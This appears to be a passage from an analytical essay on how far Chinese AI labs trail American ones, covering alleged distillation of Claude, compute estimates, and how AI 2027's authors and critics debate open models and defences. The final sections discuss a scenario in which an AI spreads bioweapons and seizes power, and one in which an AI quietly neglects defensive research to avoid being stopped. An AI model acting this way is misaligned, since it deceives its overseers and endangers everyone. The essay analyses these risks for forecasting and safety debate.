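| September 2026 | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals are not counts of training examples. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own models' work, and collected exchanges for training. Z.ai used Claude largely to clean up data it had already extracted. Alibaba also used Claude for AI research, including model design. If the claim about customers' requests is true, anyone who tested DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models through the companies' own services, instead of downloading the weights, may sometimes have been testing Claude.

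DeepSeek's figure for February is surprisingly small. DeepSeek had generated about 800,000 examples of its own for R1's second fine-tuning, more than five times the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic had detected. Unless Anthropic missed most of the traffic, Claude alone probably didn't contribute much to DeepSeek's models up to that point. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have mattered much more.

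The allegations also suggest that distillation can be fast. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Caixin Global, the American agencies claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. K3 came out about four to six weeks after Fable 5.

### Replies and independent evidence

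The companies have mostly kept quiet. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's memo when Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, reported on Anthropic's first accusations. Alibaba did not answer the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June, as Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, note. They quote Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime and who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". (Anthropic accused SenseTime itself in September, of training on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors.)

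On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made their allegations in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of how these companies develop AI. None of the six replied to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and the commerce ministry called them "groundless and legally unsound".

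OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic has long campaigned for tighter export controls. Their claims are hard to check because only the American companies can see the traffic on their own services. The accusations have not led to lawsuits, which might have tested the evidence. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies prefer lobbying to suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

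Other American companies disagree with them about what to do. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse a normal development method with unauthorized copying. These companies also have interests in the matter. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Meta used distillation to train an open model it released in August.

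The joint advisory supports the claim that distillation happened, but it isn't fully independent, because OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for the investigation. Anthropic's *2028* also quotes Chinese sources. A former ByteDance researcher called distillation a shortcut that saves laboratories from building their own data pipelines, and an article in a state-owned outlet described it as a "back door" they depend on. Large-scale distillation probably took place, but none of this evidence shows how far behind the Chinese models would have been without it.

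The case is weaker for R1. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used distilled data to train it, but DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The replications of R1-Zero suggest that DeepSeek didn't need a stronger teacher model for its main result, although it could have used one elsewhere.

The best evidence on secrecy comes from Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil either model, yet by the end of September it was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in hacking ability, according to Ruberry. This roughly fits Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, since Mythos Preview came out in April.

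Anthropic reports that Z.ai gave up on distilling Fable 5's cyber skills because of the model's safeguards, and turned to another American laboratory's best model. Withholding one model therefore does little to prevent distillation if a competitor sells one that is just as good. OpenBrain's secrecy would stop distillation only to the extent that OpenBrain was also ahead of the other American companies.

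Companies may also be able to limit distillation without withdrawing their products. In October, Anthropic said early results showed that new safeguards had reduced the data distillers obtained by 90–99%, according to EconoTimes. If those results hold and other companies achieve similar reductions, a longer lag in later Chinese models would suggest that distillation had mattered a lot.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

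Anthropic argues in *2028* that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers but too little compute to keep up by themselves. It says they stay close by getting American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and by using American models without permission, both for distillation and as tools for AI research.

Anthropic's two scenarios differ in what Washington does about this. In one, the government closes both routes, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, with the lead growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. Chinese models now lag by six to eight months on the more demanding tests, so the forecast implies that American policy would add four to 18 months to the lead.

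Anthropic also argues that chip controls limit distillation, because distilling at scale takes advanced chips. This is true up to a point, but DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen suggests that distilling a skill takes much less compute than developing it through reinforcement learning, so a company short of chips would have more reason to distil.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He lists Chinese dependence on distillation among seven assumptions he considers unfounded. His short reply cites a warning by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that Anthropic's broad language could harm American developers, and doubts that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books should be complaining. These are fair objections to the proposed remedy and to Anthropic's standing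 to complain, but they don't show that Chinese laboratories could manage without distillation.

### People and leaks

Employees who change companies can carry unpublished knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and in 2025 Meta hired researchers from several competitors for its new superintelligence laboratory. Such moves probably help explain why American companies are so close to one another in capability.

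Some researchers have moved to China too. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Tencent later made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. DeepSeek relied less on such recruits. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind its main papers had never studied or worked outside China. China has many researchers of its own. In a sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 41% worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis cited by EconoTimes.

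Rivals can also learn from leaks which research directions seem promising. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had made progress on mathematics with a project called Q*. In July 2024 it reported that the same project, renamed Strawberry, aimed to improve reasoning. Competitors therefore had a hint about o1 before OpenAI announced it, although there is no public evidence that DeepSeek acted on the hint.

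People would still change jobs and talk to journalists if a leader became secretive, so this route would survive better than distillation. But they would have less to pass on. In AI 2027, few OpenBrain employees know about its best models, and AIs later do most of the research, so fewer people understand the methods. Delays would also leave rivals further behind. If an employee takes a month to start work elsewhere while OpenBrain's AI R&D progress multiplier is 25, OpenBrain makes about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress in that month. The new employer could still learn something useful, but not enough to catch up.

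### Original work and sharing within China

Chinese laboratories have also produced methods that others wanted, including DeepSeek's GRPO and multi-head latent attention. GRPO spread quickly in America, where Nvidia and the Berkeley group behind DeepScaleR used it to train reasoning models. Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory, was just as available. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reveal too little about their models for outsiders to know whether they use either method.

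Moonshot's work on Muon shows how American and Chinese researchers exchange ideas. Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns errors in training into changes to a model's parameters. The American researcher Keller Jordan and his collaborators introduced it in 2024 and tested it on small models. In February 2025 Moonshot published changes that made it work on larger models, and estimated that it needed about half as much compute as the standard optimizer to reach the same result. Moonshot then used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

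None of this work requires an American leader to publish anything, but it does require compute for experiments. That need is Anthropic's main reason for thinking Chinese inventions won't make up for the shortage of chips. Chinese laboratories would also be at a disadvantage if only the leader, OpenBrain, were secretive, because it could read every Chinese paper and use whatever helped while they learned nothing in return.

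Open weights also let Chinese companies build on one another's work. Moonshot based Kimi K2's design closely on DeepSeek-V3, including its attention method. Z.ai's GLM-5 used a later DeepSeek technique, sparse attention, which saves computation on long texts by applying attention only to the most relevant earlier tokens. Both companies could skip some of the experiments DeepSeek had already run. In AI 2027, China merges its laboratories around DeepCent, which lets them share both findings and chips. Open releases let companies share findings without merging, but each company still has to find its own chips.

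This sharing would survive American secrecy, provided that Chinese companies kept releasing their weights.

### Why Chinese companies release weights, and whether they will continue

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that a company's real protection is the knowledge its team builds up. He also said that publishing earns respect and attracts talented people.

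Chinese laboratories also have commercial reasons to release open models. Foreign customers who wouldn't send their data to China can run an open model on their own machines. American companies can sell access to it, as the search company Perplexity did with R1 and Kimi K2.5, according to ChinAI. Having others run the model matters to a company with too few chips to serve the whole world itself. A company that is behind also has less to lose by publishing, because the leader already has something better.

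That last reason would disappear if a Chinese company took the lead, and the others could weaken as these companies try to make money. Some already keep their best models closed. Alibaba published the weights of many smaller Qwen models but released Qwen3-Max in September 2025 only as a paid service. ByteDance has kept its main Doubao models closed. Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories in general seemed to be moving towards closed models. That claim looks too broad, since DeepSeek released V4 Pro's weights in April and Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in July.

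If more companies follow Alibaba, Chinese laboratories will learn less from one another, and outsiders will find it harder to tell how good their best models are.

| Means of keeping up | Evidence that it helped | What happens if the leader stops publishing and releasing |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods, and knowing what works | Strong: DeepSeek built on American research and released R1 130 days after o1-preview | Old papers remain useful, but rivals get little new help |
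| Distillation | Large-scale use is likely, but nobody has measured its effect on the lag | It stops for the leader's withheld models and continues with any competitor's public ones |
| Staff movement and leaks | Several known moves to China, with unknown effects | It continues, but fewer people know the methods and their knowledge dates faster |
| Original Chinese research | Strong: other laboratories use GRPO and multi-head latent attention | It continues, limited by compute for experiments |
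| Sharing among Chinese laboratories | Strong: Kimi K2 and GLM-5 use DeepSeek's published designs | It continues for as long as Chinese companies publish |

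## How do AI 2027's authors read R1 and its successors?

AI 2027, published in April 2025, depicted one American company clearly ahead of its rivals. By February 2026 its authors thought the top American companies were within two months of one another. They apparently still expect China to trail because it has less compute, and they don't see R1 as strong evidence against this.

### The footnote on R1

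Kokotajlo and colleagues put DeepCent six months behind OpenBrain and compared this gap with R1 in a footnote. They thought the true gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek was wider than the month or so between the releases of o1 and R1. OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months, so it presumably had an earlier version about as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out.

This is a reasonable guess about OpenAI's internal models. The earlier o1-preview was probably weaker than R1, but OpenAI would have needed time to test the full o1 before releasing it in December, so OpenAI may well have had a model at R1's level by the autumn.

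However, the footnote corrects only for OpenAI's delay, and DeepSeek also had some version of R1 weeks before releasing it. The real gap between two laboratories is the public lag, plus the time the leader held its model before release, minus the time the follower held its own. If OpenAI had a model as good as R1 three months before it released o1, and DeepSeek had R1 one month before releasing it, the public lag of 1.5 months becomes a real gap of 1.5 + 3 − 1, or 3.5 months. Leaving out DeepSeek's delay would make it 4.5. Both figures are much more than a month, so the footnote's conclusion holds.

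### How AI Futures Project got three to six months

Many readers thought AI 2027 underestimated China. AI Futures Project replied with *Why America Wins* (2025), which explains why China stays three to six months behind in the scenario. In the scenario itself, the gap is only two months for a while after China steals Agent-2. The explanation has five steps and is almost entirely about compute.

1. In 2024 America had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China had about 15%, and everyone else had 10%.
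2. These shares stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive.
3. A laboratory's strength depends on the compute in a single project, and both countries' chips are spread over many companies. Google has about 15% of the world's compute, OpenAI has 5–10%, and DeepSeek has barely 1%.
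4. From 2026 China pools its compute, which gives one national project 10% of the world's total. American companies stay separate, but the leader's share grows to 15–20%.
5. The leading American project therefore has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one.

The second step is roughly correct. A quarter of the spending at 1.6 times the price buys about 16% as much compute, a little less than the 20% China started with. On these figures, the American advantage would grow slightly.

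AI Futures Project calls the result a "modest compute lead" and forecasts that China will lag by three to six months, but doesn't show how it derives the lag from the lead. It also describes its assumptions as conservative, because it assumes that the US enforces the export controls badly and that China merges its projects quickly. If either assumption is wrong, it expects a larger American lead.

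*Why America Wins* is also the authors' fullest discussion of R1. AI Futures Project found R1 remarkable for its price and admits that the model raised the worry that China was moving ahead in algorithms, but gives two reasons for worrying less. One is the $1.6 billion estimate of DeepSeek's costs, though that was never the cost of R1. The better reason is that American models from about the same time were more capable for their price. It concludes that R1 was an extraordinary achievement for a company with DeepSeek's resources, but not a sign that China had better methods overall.

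Some readers had argued that China's many researchers could make up for its shortage of chips. AI Futures Project isn't sure China has more talent, since America attracts researchers from all over the world. It also thinks talent matters less than it seems, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its takeoff model, adding AI systems that are each as good as the best human researchers makes the research workforce 1,000 times larger but research only 25 times faster. It says a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" on that scale.

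But judging by the same numbers, it probably would. If every doubling of talent speeds up research by the same proportion, and a 1,000-fold increase speeds it up 25-fold, then doubling the talent makes research about 1.4 times faster and quadrupling it about 1.9 times faster. In AI 2027, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster in early 2026, which the scenario treats as an important advantage. The returns to talent probably diminish as the workforce grows, in which case the first doubling would speed up research even more. So if China really did have two to four times as much talent, it could make up for a good part of a modest compute disadvantage, at least until AI systems did most of the research.

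### Alexander's one to two years

Scott Alexander gave a different estimate of America's lead later in 2025, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that the safety laws then under discussion would add only 1–2% to the cost of training a model, which he considered trivial compared with America's advantage in chips. He estimated that America had ten times China's compute, and that this was worth a lead of about one to two years, or between half a generation and a full generation of models.

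Alexander agrees with AI Futures Project about the Chinese models themselves. He finds no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 that China uses compute more efficiently, and he thinks most algorithmic advances in one country soon spread to the other or are stolen. He therefore expects model quality to depend mainly on compute.

His estimate of the lag is still several times longer than three to six months, mainly because he compares whole countries, while AI Futures Project compares the largest project in each. Another reason is that he says America has ten times China's compute, while *Why America Wins* says five times. Epoch AI's later figures imply about seven times.

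If every tenfold advantage in compute adds the same lead, T, then a country or company with R times its rival's compute is ahead by T × log₁₀(R). Alexander puts T at 12 to 24 months.

| Comparison | American compute divided by Chinese | Implied Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American company and a merged Chinese project (*Why America Wins*) | 1.5–2 | 2–7 months |
| All of America and all of China (*Why America Wins*) | 5 | 8–17 months |
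| OpenAI and DeepSeek without a merger (*Why America Wins*) | 5–10 | 8–24 months |
| All of America and all of China (Alexander) | 10 | 12–24 months |

The two estimates therefore agree on how compute affects the lag. Alexander's rule puts AI Futures Project's merged Chinese project two to seven months behind, which includes the other estimate of three to six months. The estimates differ because of the merger. Without it, AI Futures Project's figures for OpenAI and DeepSeek imply a lag of at least eight months.

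### Has China merged its laboratories?

In AI 2027, China's leader commits to an all-out AI effort in mid-2026. The government sets up a system for companies to share what they learn, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The collective soon controls almost half of China's AI compute, and the government creates a special zone for its data centre and staff next to the country's largest nuclear power plant.

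There is no sign of this in the record of 2026. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Xiaomi have continued to release competing models, and Alibaba has kept some of its best ones to itself. The Chinese government doesn't seem to have the priorities that the scenario gives it either. Kyle Chan, who testified about China to a US House of Representatives committee in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI throughout the economy, in fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and government services, and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence.

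Alexander had described China in much the same way. He called its strategy "fast follow": for about ten years China accepts being one or two years behind in models while it builds up its chip industry, and it tries to win by putting AI to use faster than America does. He thought Chinese leaders would be far less relaxed about this if they believed in superintelligence. (He makes an exception for DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.)

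It is a little early to call the merger a failed prediction. In the scenario, the merger isn't complete until 2027, and at first the companies share only ideas while they finish their existing work. Chinese companies already share many ideas by publishing their models and methods. But they haven't pooled their chips, and the forecast of three to six months depends on their doing so.

If China did pool them, the fourth and fifth steps of the argument would hold up fairly well. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. AI Futures Project assumes that two-thirds of China's compute goes to the national project, which would be about 1.1 million. OpenAI was using 1.74 million, about 1.6 times as many. The American leader's share was smaller than the 15–20% that AI Futures Project expected for 2026–27, but so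 was China's.

### The forecast for mid-2026

The forecast lag of about six months was close to the six to eight months measured by the more demanding tests. However, the scenario measures DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain's best models, including unreleased ones. The argument in the R1 footnote therefore applies here too. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the full gap in mid-2026 was more than six to eight months, and the forecast slightly underestimated China's lag.

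AI 2027 was about right on the lag, but the merger it relied on didn't happen. Alexander described Chinese policy more accurately, but his estimate of a one-to-two-year lag was too long for released models. Compute alone would have predicted a wider gap than the tests found. Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, eWeek reports. By Alexander's rule, that would give them a lead of one to four years. Anthropic, which has an interest in stressing America's advantage, also describes a substantial American lead in compute but concedes that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models.

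Either a tenfold advantage in chips gives less than a year's lead, or something is making up for China's shortage of chips. AI Futures Project argues in *Why America Wins* that algorithmic secrets leak quickly, which keeps all the big companies in both countries within about a year of one another. This is a likely explanation, and distillation probably helps as well. If that is why the gap is six months and not 12 or more, its size depends on how much American companies reveal, as well as on how many chips each side has.

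The forecast's success may also have required little foresight. In May 2025, a month after AI 2027 came out, the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated from public ratings that Chinese models were about three to six months behind. The figure may have been low, since it relied on users' votes. Still, anyone who assumed that this gap would persist would have been nearly as accurate about mid-2026 as AI 2027 was.

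### Why the scenario has one leading American company

The authors' main change of mind is about how far apart the top American companies are. On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which compares the scenario with events sentence by sentence. They found that AI progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace on measures they could quantify. The scenario puts other companies 3–9 months behind OpenBrain, but they wrote that the race looked closer, with "more like a 0-2 month lead" between the top American companies.

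The post doesn't name the leading company. A reader objected in the comments that no company was really in the lead, since each was ahead at different things. The post doesn't grade the gap with China, because the scenario gives no figure for it until mid-2026.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, Lifland explained how the assumption got into the scenario. He wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. He recalls that OpenAI seemed to be ahead at the time, and the team predicted by default that things would stay as they were. Closer to publication they noticed that the race was tightening, but they didn't change the scenario because each event affects the ones after it, so a big change would have meant rewriting much of the story. Moving the takeoff by a year or two would have been a lot of work for the same reason.

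He now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the authors could have predicted this. OpenAI was ahead mainly because it had started using far more compute before its rivals did. If the authors had guessed that compute would be spread across several companies, he says, they should also have guessed that the race would be close.

Alexander's rule supports him. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.1 times as much compute as Google DeepMind and 1.5 times as much as Anthropic, on Epoch AI's central estimates. Under the rule, those ratios would give OpenAI a lead of about two to four weeks over Google DeepMind and two to four months over Anthropic, which is roughly how close the companies' models were. *Why America Wins* had reported in 2025 that Google owned more compute than OpenAI used, so the authors had much of the relevant information soon after they published the scenario,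 if not before.

Compute explains the race among American companies better than it explains the gap with China. This may be because the big American companies all have enough chips to run experiments of a similar size and can hire from one another.

Lifland thinks a close race would change the story in both good and bad ways. Companies would probably keep a smaller gap between their internal and public models, so outsiders would know more about what AI could do. Power would be less concentrated, because different companies would decide how their AIs behave and could check one another. But American companies would be racing each other as well as China, with little trust between them. They might also build AIs with a wider variety of goals, some aligned with their makers' wishes and some not.

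He recommends a scenario by Steven Veld, who worked with the group, as an example of a story with several competitors. AI Futures Project published it in January 2026 as *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*

Lifland still thinks one company could win in the end. He suspects that small leads become more decisive as AI gets more powerful, though he says this might not be true. He thinks even a two-month lead would be very large in a fast takeoff. A company with better AI could also get more value out of each chip, so it might be able to buy chips from its rivals. And the government might come to rely on one company's AIs even if others were almost as good, which could let that company crush its competitors.

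So he no longer claims that one American company will be clearly ahead when the takeoff begins, but he still thinks a company that gets slightly ahead during it could pull away. Released models are evidence about how close the companies are before a takeoff, but they provide little evidence about whether a small lead would grow during one.

### What AI 2040 assumes

The AI Futures Project's next big scenario might seem to go further. Axios' *First look* (2026), published on 9 July, the same day as the scenario, quotes its call for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to approach superintelligence slowly and safely. They would do so under a deal between the major powers, in which America and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

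But AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries act as the authors would expect, including by trying to thwart America when they have reason to. Having several companies at similar levels is a goal of the scenario's deal, so it doesn't show that the authors expect companies to stay level without one.

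The goal still differs sharply from AI 2027, whose slowdown ending depends on concentrating compute in OpenBrain. Lifland says in the podcast that the authors tried for a while to write a good ending that allowed more than two or three months to make AI safe, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. In AI 2040, an agreement with China provides that time. Open research would also make it much harder for any company to build a secret lead, so the plan doesn't rely on the right company being in front.

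The scenario's one relevant forecast is that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. In AI 2027, it arrives around the end of 2027.

### A later takeoff favours China

The authors still think China depends heavily on American progress. In an interview recorded in late July 2026, Kokotajlo argued that Chinese progress relies largely on American progress, so slowing down America would also slow down China, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). *Why America Wins* made a similar argument about leaky secrets a year earlier.

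But the authors now expect the takeoff later than they did, and *Why America Wins* says America's lead depends on when it comes. AI Futures Project wrote that China would be "in a strong position" if the takeoff didn't come until the 2030s. The project expected that if Washington kept enforcing the export controls poorly, China would make significant numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s, and America's slight lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, a large lead could last until 2035 or beyond.

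In the podcast, Lifland says Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from 2028 to 2030 after AI 2027 came out. Lifland's own median was 2035, though he was thinking of moving it to 2034. If those dates are right and enforcement stays weak, the authors' own argument no longer implies that America will have a lead when AGI arrives.

Compute hasn't followed that path so far. America's share has grown since R1, and Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. Policy could change this faster than Chinese factories could. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that in 2026 America would add 31 times as much compute as China with no smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington also allowed sales of advanced chips to China. By Alexander's rule, a twofold advantage gives America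 a lead of about four to seven months, before counting any help China gets from leaked secrets or distillation.

*A 2032 takeoff story*, a later scenario posted under the name Romeo and apparently by AI 2027's co-author Romeo Dean, describes a world where China does catch up. Superintelligence is still about 18 months away when AI can do the work of the best programmers, and progress depends on a new kind of AI that learns continuously from use. In the slower of the story's two branches, China edges into the lead because it builds more compute, largely by building more robots, and uses AI more widely. It also benefits from having five times as many researchers as America, or twice as many after adjusting for quality.

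## What do the critics say, and how do the authors answer?

Most criticism of AI 2027 has been about its dates, as Vitalik Buterin observed in July 2025. Some critics object instead that actors other than OpenBrain matter too little in it. They say that open models have almost no role, nobody builds good enough defences, and Chinese AI never turns out well. R1 gives a good deal of support to some of these objections and hardly any to others.

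### Open models barely appear

Andrew Dickson's *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* (2025) criticizes AI 2027 and similar forecasts for leaving out open-source AI. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Dickson objects that these forecasts treat AI as a contest between one or two companies and governments, even though anyone can already download DeepSeek-V3 or Meta's Llama 4.

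He doesn't oppose open models in general, but he thinks their risks are harder to control. Countries such as North Korea, which may never train a frontier model, could use a year-old open model for military purposes. Slowing down the leading companies could make things worse, because terrorists would have longer to use open models before a friendly superintelligence existed to stop them.

Dickson claims that AI 2027 doesn't mention open models. This is narrowly wrong, because one sentence includes an open-weight model among those that match or beat Agent-0. Dickson found the term "open source" only once, in a passage about activists, and he may have missed the other sentence because the authors wrote "open-weights" there. That sentence is still a weak answer to his criticism, since nobody in the story then does anything with the open model.

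Kokotajlo replied to Dickson in the comments that a year is already a long time in AI, but that "during the intelligence explosion it is so long that it means irrelevance". He imagined that a minor laboratory might release an open equivalent of OpenBrain's February 2027 model in 2028, though the obvious dangers might deter it. By then, he suggested, superintelligent AIs with access to intelligence agencies' data would probably catch any terrorists who tried to use the model to build a weapon.

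Dickson raised a worse case from AI 2027 itself. In February 2028 of the slowdown ending, a model called Safer-3 can plan the release of mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. Releasing them would probably destroy the biosphere. With a one-year lag, anyone could download a model that capable by February 2029. Kokotajlo replied that the superintelligent AIs of that time would know how to stop mirror life, or at least how to protect people from it. He added that he wasn't confident about this, and that the authors had had very little space.

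When Dickson asked for surveys or papers showing that a year's lag would mean irrelevance, Kokotajlo said it depended on how fast the takeoff was and pointed to AI 2027's own research. He had no survey and wouldn't have trusted one, because he thinks hardly anyone has considered the subject seriously. His reply therefore relies on the forecast and isn't separate evidence for it, so it gives someone who doubts a fast takeoff no new reason to dismiss open models.

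The reply also works better against some dangers than others. A model a year behind would probably lose a contest for power with the leader's AI. But terrorists with a biological weapon would only need to get past whatever defences people had actually installed, not outthink the leader's AI.

Before the takeoff, there are no superintelligent AIs to help, so for 2025 to 2027 Kokotajlo argues instead that open models won't be good enough to make a supervirus by themselves and that few groups want one. He said he would worry much more if someone showed him, for example, ten groups that wanted to build one and lacked only the knowledge. This argument is more about terrorists than about AI, so the record of model releases can't settle it.

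R1 and its successors strengthen Dickson's factual case. He assumed that open models were about a year behind, and most tests since then have put the gap at four to eight months. If a six-month lag persisted through the takeoff, the public would have something like Safer-3 by August 2028. But he and Kokotajlo disagree about whether the lag would mean the same thing during a takeoff.

Another reader, commenting under Dickson's post, drew a more worrying lesson from reasoning models. Governments could in principle control AI that improves only through ever-larger training runs, because those require data centres full of expensive chips, which are hard to hide. But training existing models to reason turned out to be cheap: DeepScaleR, one of the small projects that followed R1, cost about $4,500. If a similarly cheap method turned a mid-sized open model into a weak form of AGI, a treaty on large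 data centres wouldn't cover it.

That argument depends heavily on R1. OpenAI had shown that reasoning training worked, but DeepSeek and its imitators showed how easily others could do it. But the same reader admits that DeepScaleR's model is terrible at everything except high school mathematics. A cheap method that produced broad ability would be a much bigger discovery than R1's.

Dickson has since repeated his complaint in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, this time about a Dario Amodei essay of nearly 20,000 words that never mentions open models. Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, addresses the subject more directly in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He writes that only open weights can make an AI truly its user's property, but that they also let criminals use it with no one to block them.

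### Rivals and defenders get stronger too

Vitalik accepts the rapid progress in AI 2027 for the sake of argument and asks why only one side seems to benefit from it. Kokotajlo reposted Vitalik's whole essay on LessWrong and commented on it passage by passage, which started one of the more detailed debates about the scenario.

The biological weapons in the race ending spread quietly until the AI triggers them with a chemical spray. Vitalik points out that in the same story people can expect cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. A world with that much technology should be able to clean its air and test for new diseases.

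He roughly estimates how much such measures would help in terms of R0, the average number of people one infected person infects in a population without immunity. If R0 falls below 1, an outbreak dies out.

| Measure | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|
| Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light | 4 times |
| Immediate warnings, so that infected people isolate | 3 times |
| A simple boost to the immune system in the airways | 1.5 times |
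| All of them together | 18 times |

Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R0 of about 12 to 18, so an 18-fold reduction would bring it to 1 or below. The three factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works just as well when the others are in place. An AI could also design a disease that spreads faster than measles. But Vitalik thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position in the world. He isn't claiming that people would win outright.

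These defences would fail if the AI controlled local security forces everywhere, could hack all of them at once, or could persuade people that they didn't need protection. Vitalik is unusually optimistic about defending against hacking. He expects programmers to use the same AI tools as attackers and to find the flaws in their software before releasing it. Part of his evidence is a decline in errors per thousand lines of code, but he got this from an AI research tool, so it should be treated with some caution. He wants everyone to counter persuasion with a loyal AI of their own, only slightly weaker than the persuader, that checks the persuader's claims.

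Defense requires someone other than the leader to have AI that is nearly as good. Vitalik Buterin writes that "defense is unrealistic precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". He therefore thinks hostility to open models and pressure on American companies to race against China could make the world more dangerous.

Kokotajlo agrees with much of this. He accepts the point about open models, shares the worry about building one dominant AI, and suspects that a real takeover would be messier than the one in AI 2027. He also agrees that a friendly superintelligence at a rival company could deploy countermeasures in time, but objects that no such rival would exist.

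In the race ending, nobody works out how to make AI loyal, and DeepCent has been racing as hard as OpenBrain. Kokotajlo imagines that during 2028 the two leaders absorb, partner with or crush everyone else, although AI 2027 doesn't describe this. OpenBrain's AIs could then publicly fund defensive research while neglecting the projects that would stop them. Strong defences in one country wouldn't be enough either. France, for example, could protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to an army of robots built in America and China.

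A race with several American companies within three months of one another would make Kokotajlo more hopeful, but only if at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. He expects that building a trustworthy AI would set a company back by more than three months. If so, the company most likely to have one would be too far behind to help, unless its competitors accepted a similar delay. A close race like the one in early 2026 would therefore meet only the first part of his condition.

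Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could lead to takeovers, replied that the six-month lag Kokotajlo considers too long seems fine, because both defending the world and taking it over require physical construction that takes years. The timeline in AI 2027 supports him, since OpenBrain has superintelligence around the end of 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030. A friendly company that stayed six months behind would have about two years to prepare.

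Kokotajlo's case therefore has to be mainly political. By mid-2028, OpenBrain's AI has enough influence that it might already have got rid of the friendly company. Open weights would make that harder, because OpenBrain could buy a competitor but couldn't recall a model the competitor had already published. OpenBrain could still buy or seize most of the chips needed to run that model.

They also disagreed about whether OpenBrain's staff would notice their AI neglecting defensive research. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their 50 best ideas and comparing these with the AI's list. If the AI had left out a good idea, that would be suspicious, and the company could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would agree on what an omission meant. He said the public today could list many governance reforms that OpenAI hasn't made, but doesn't conclude that OpenAI is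 evil. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought OpenBrain's staff would have much more power over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he was imagining a leadership that trusted it.

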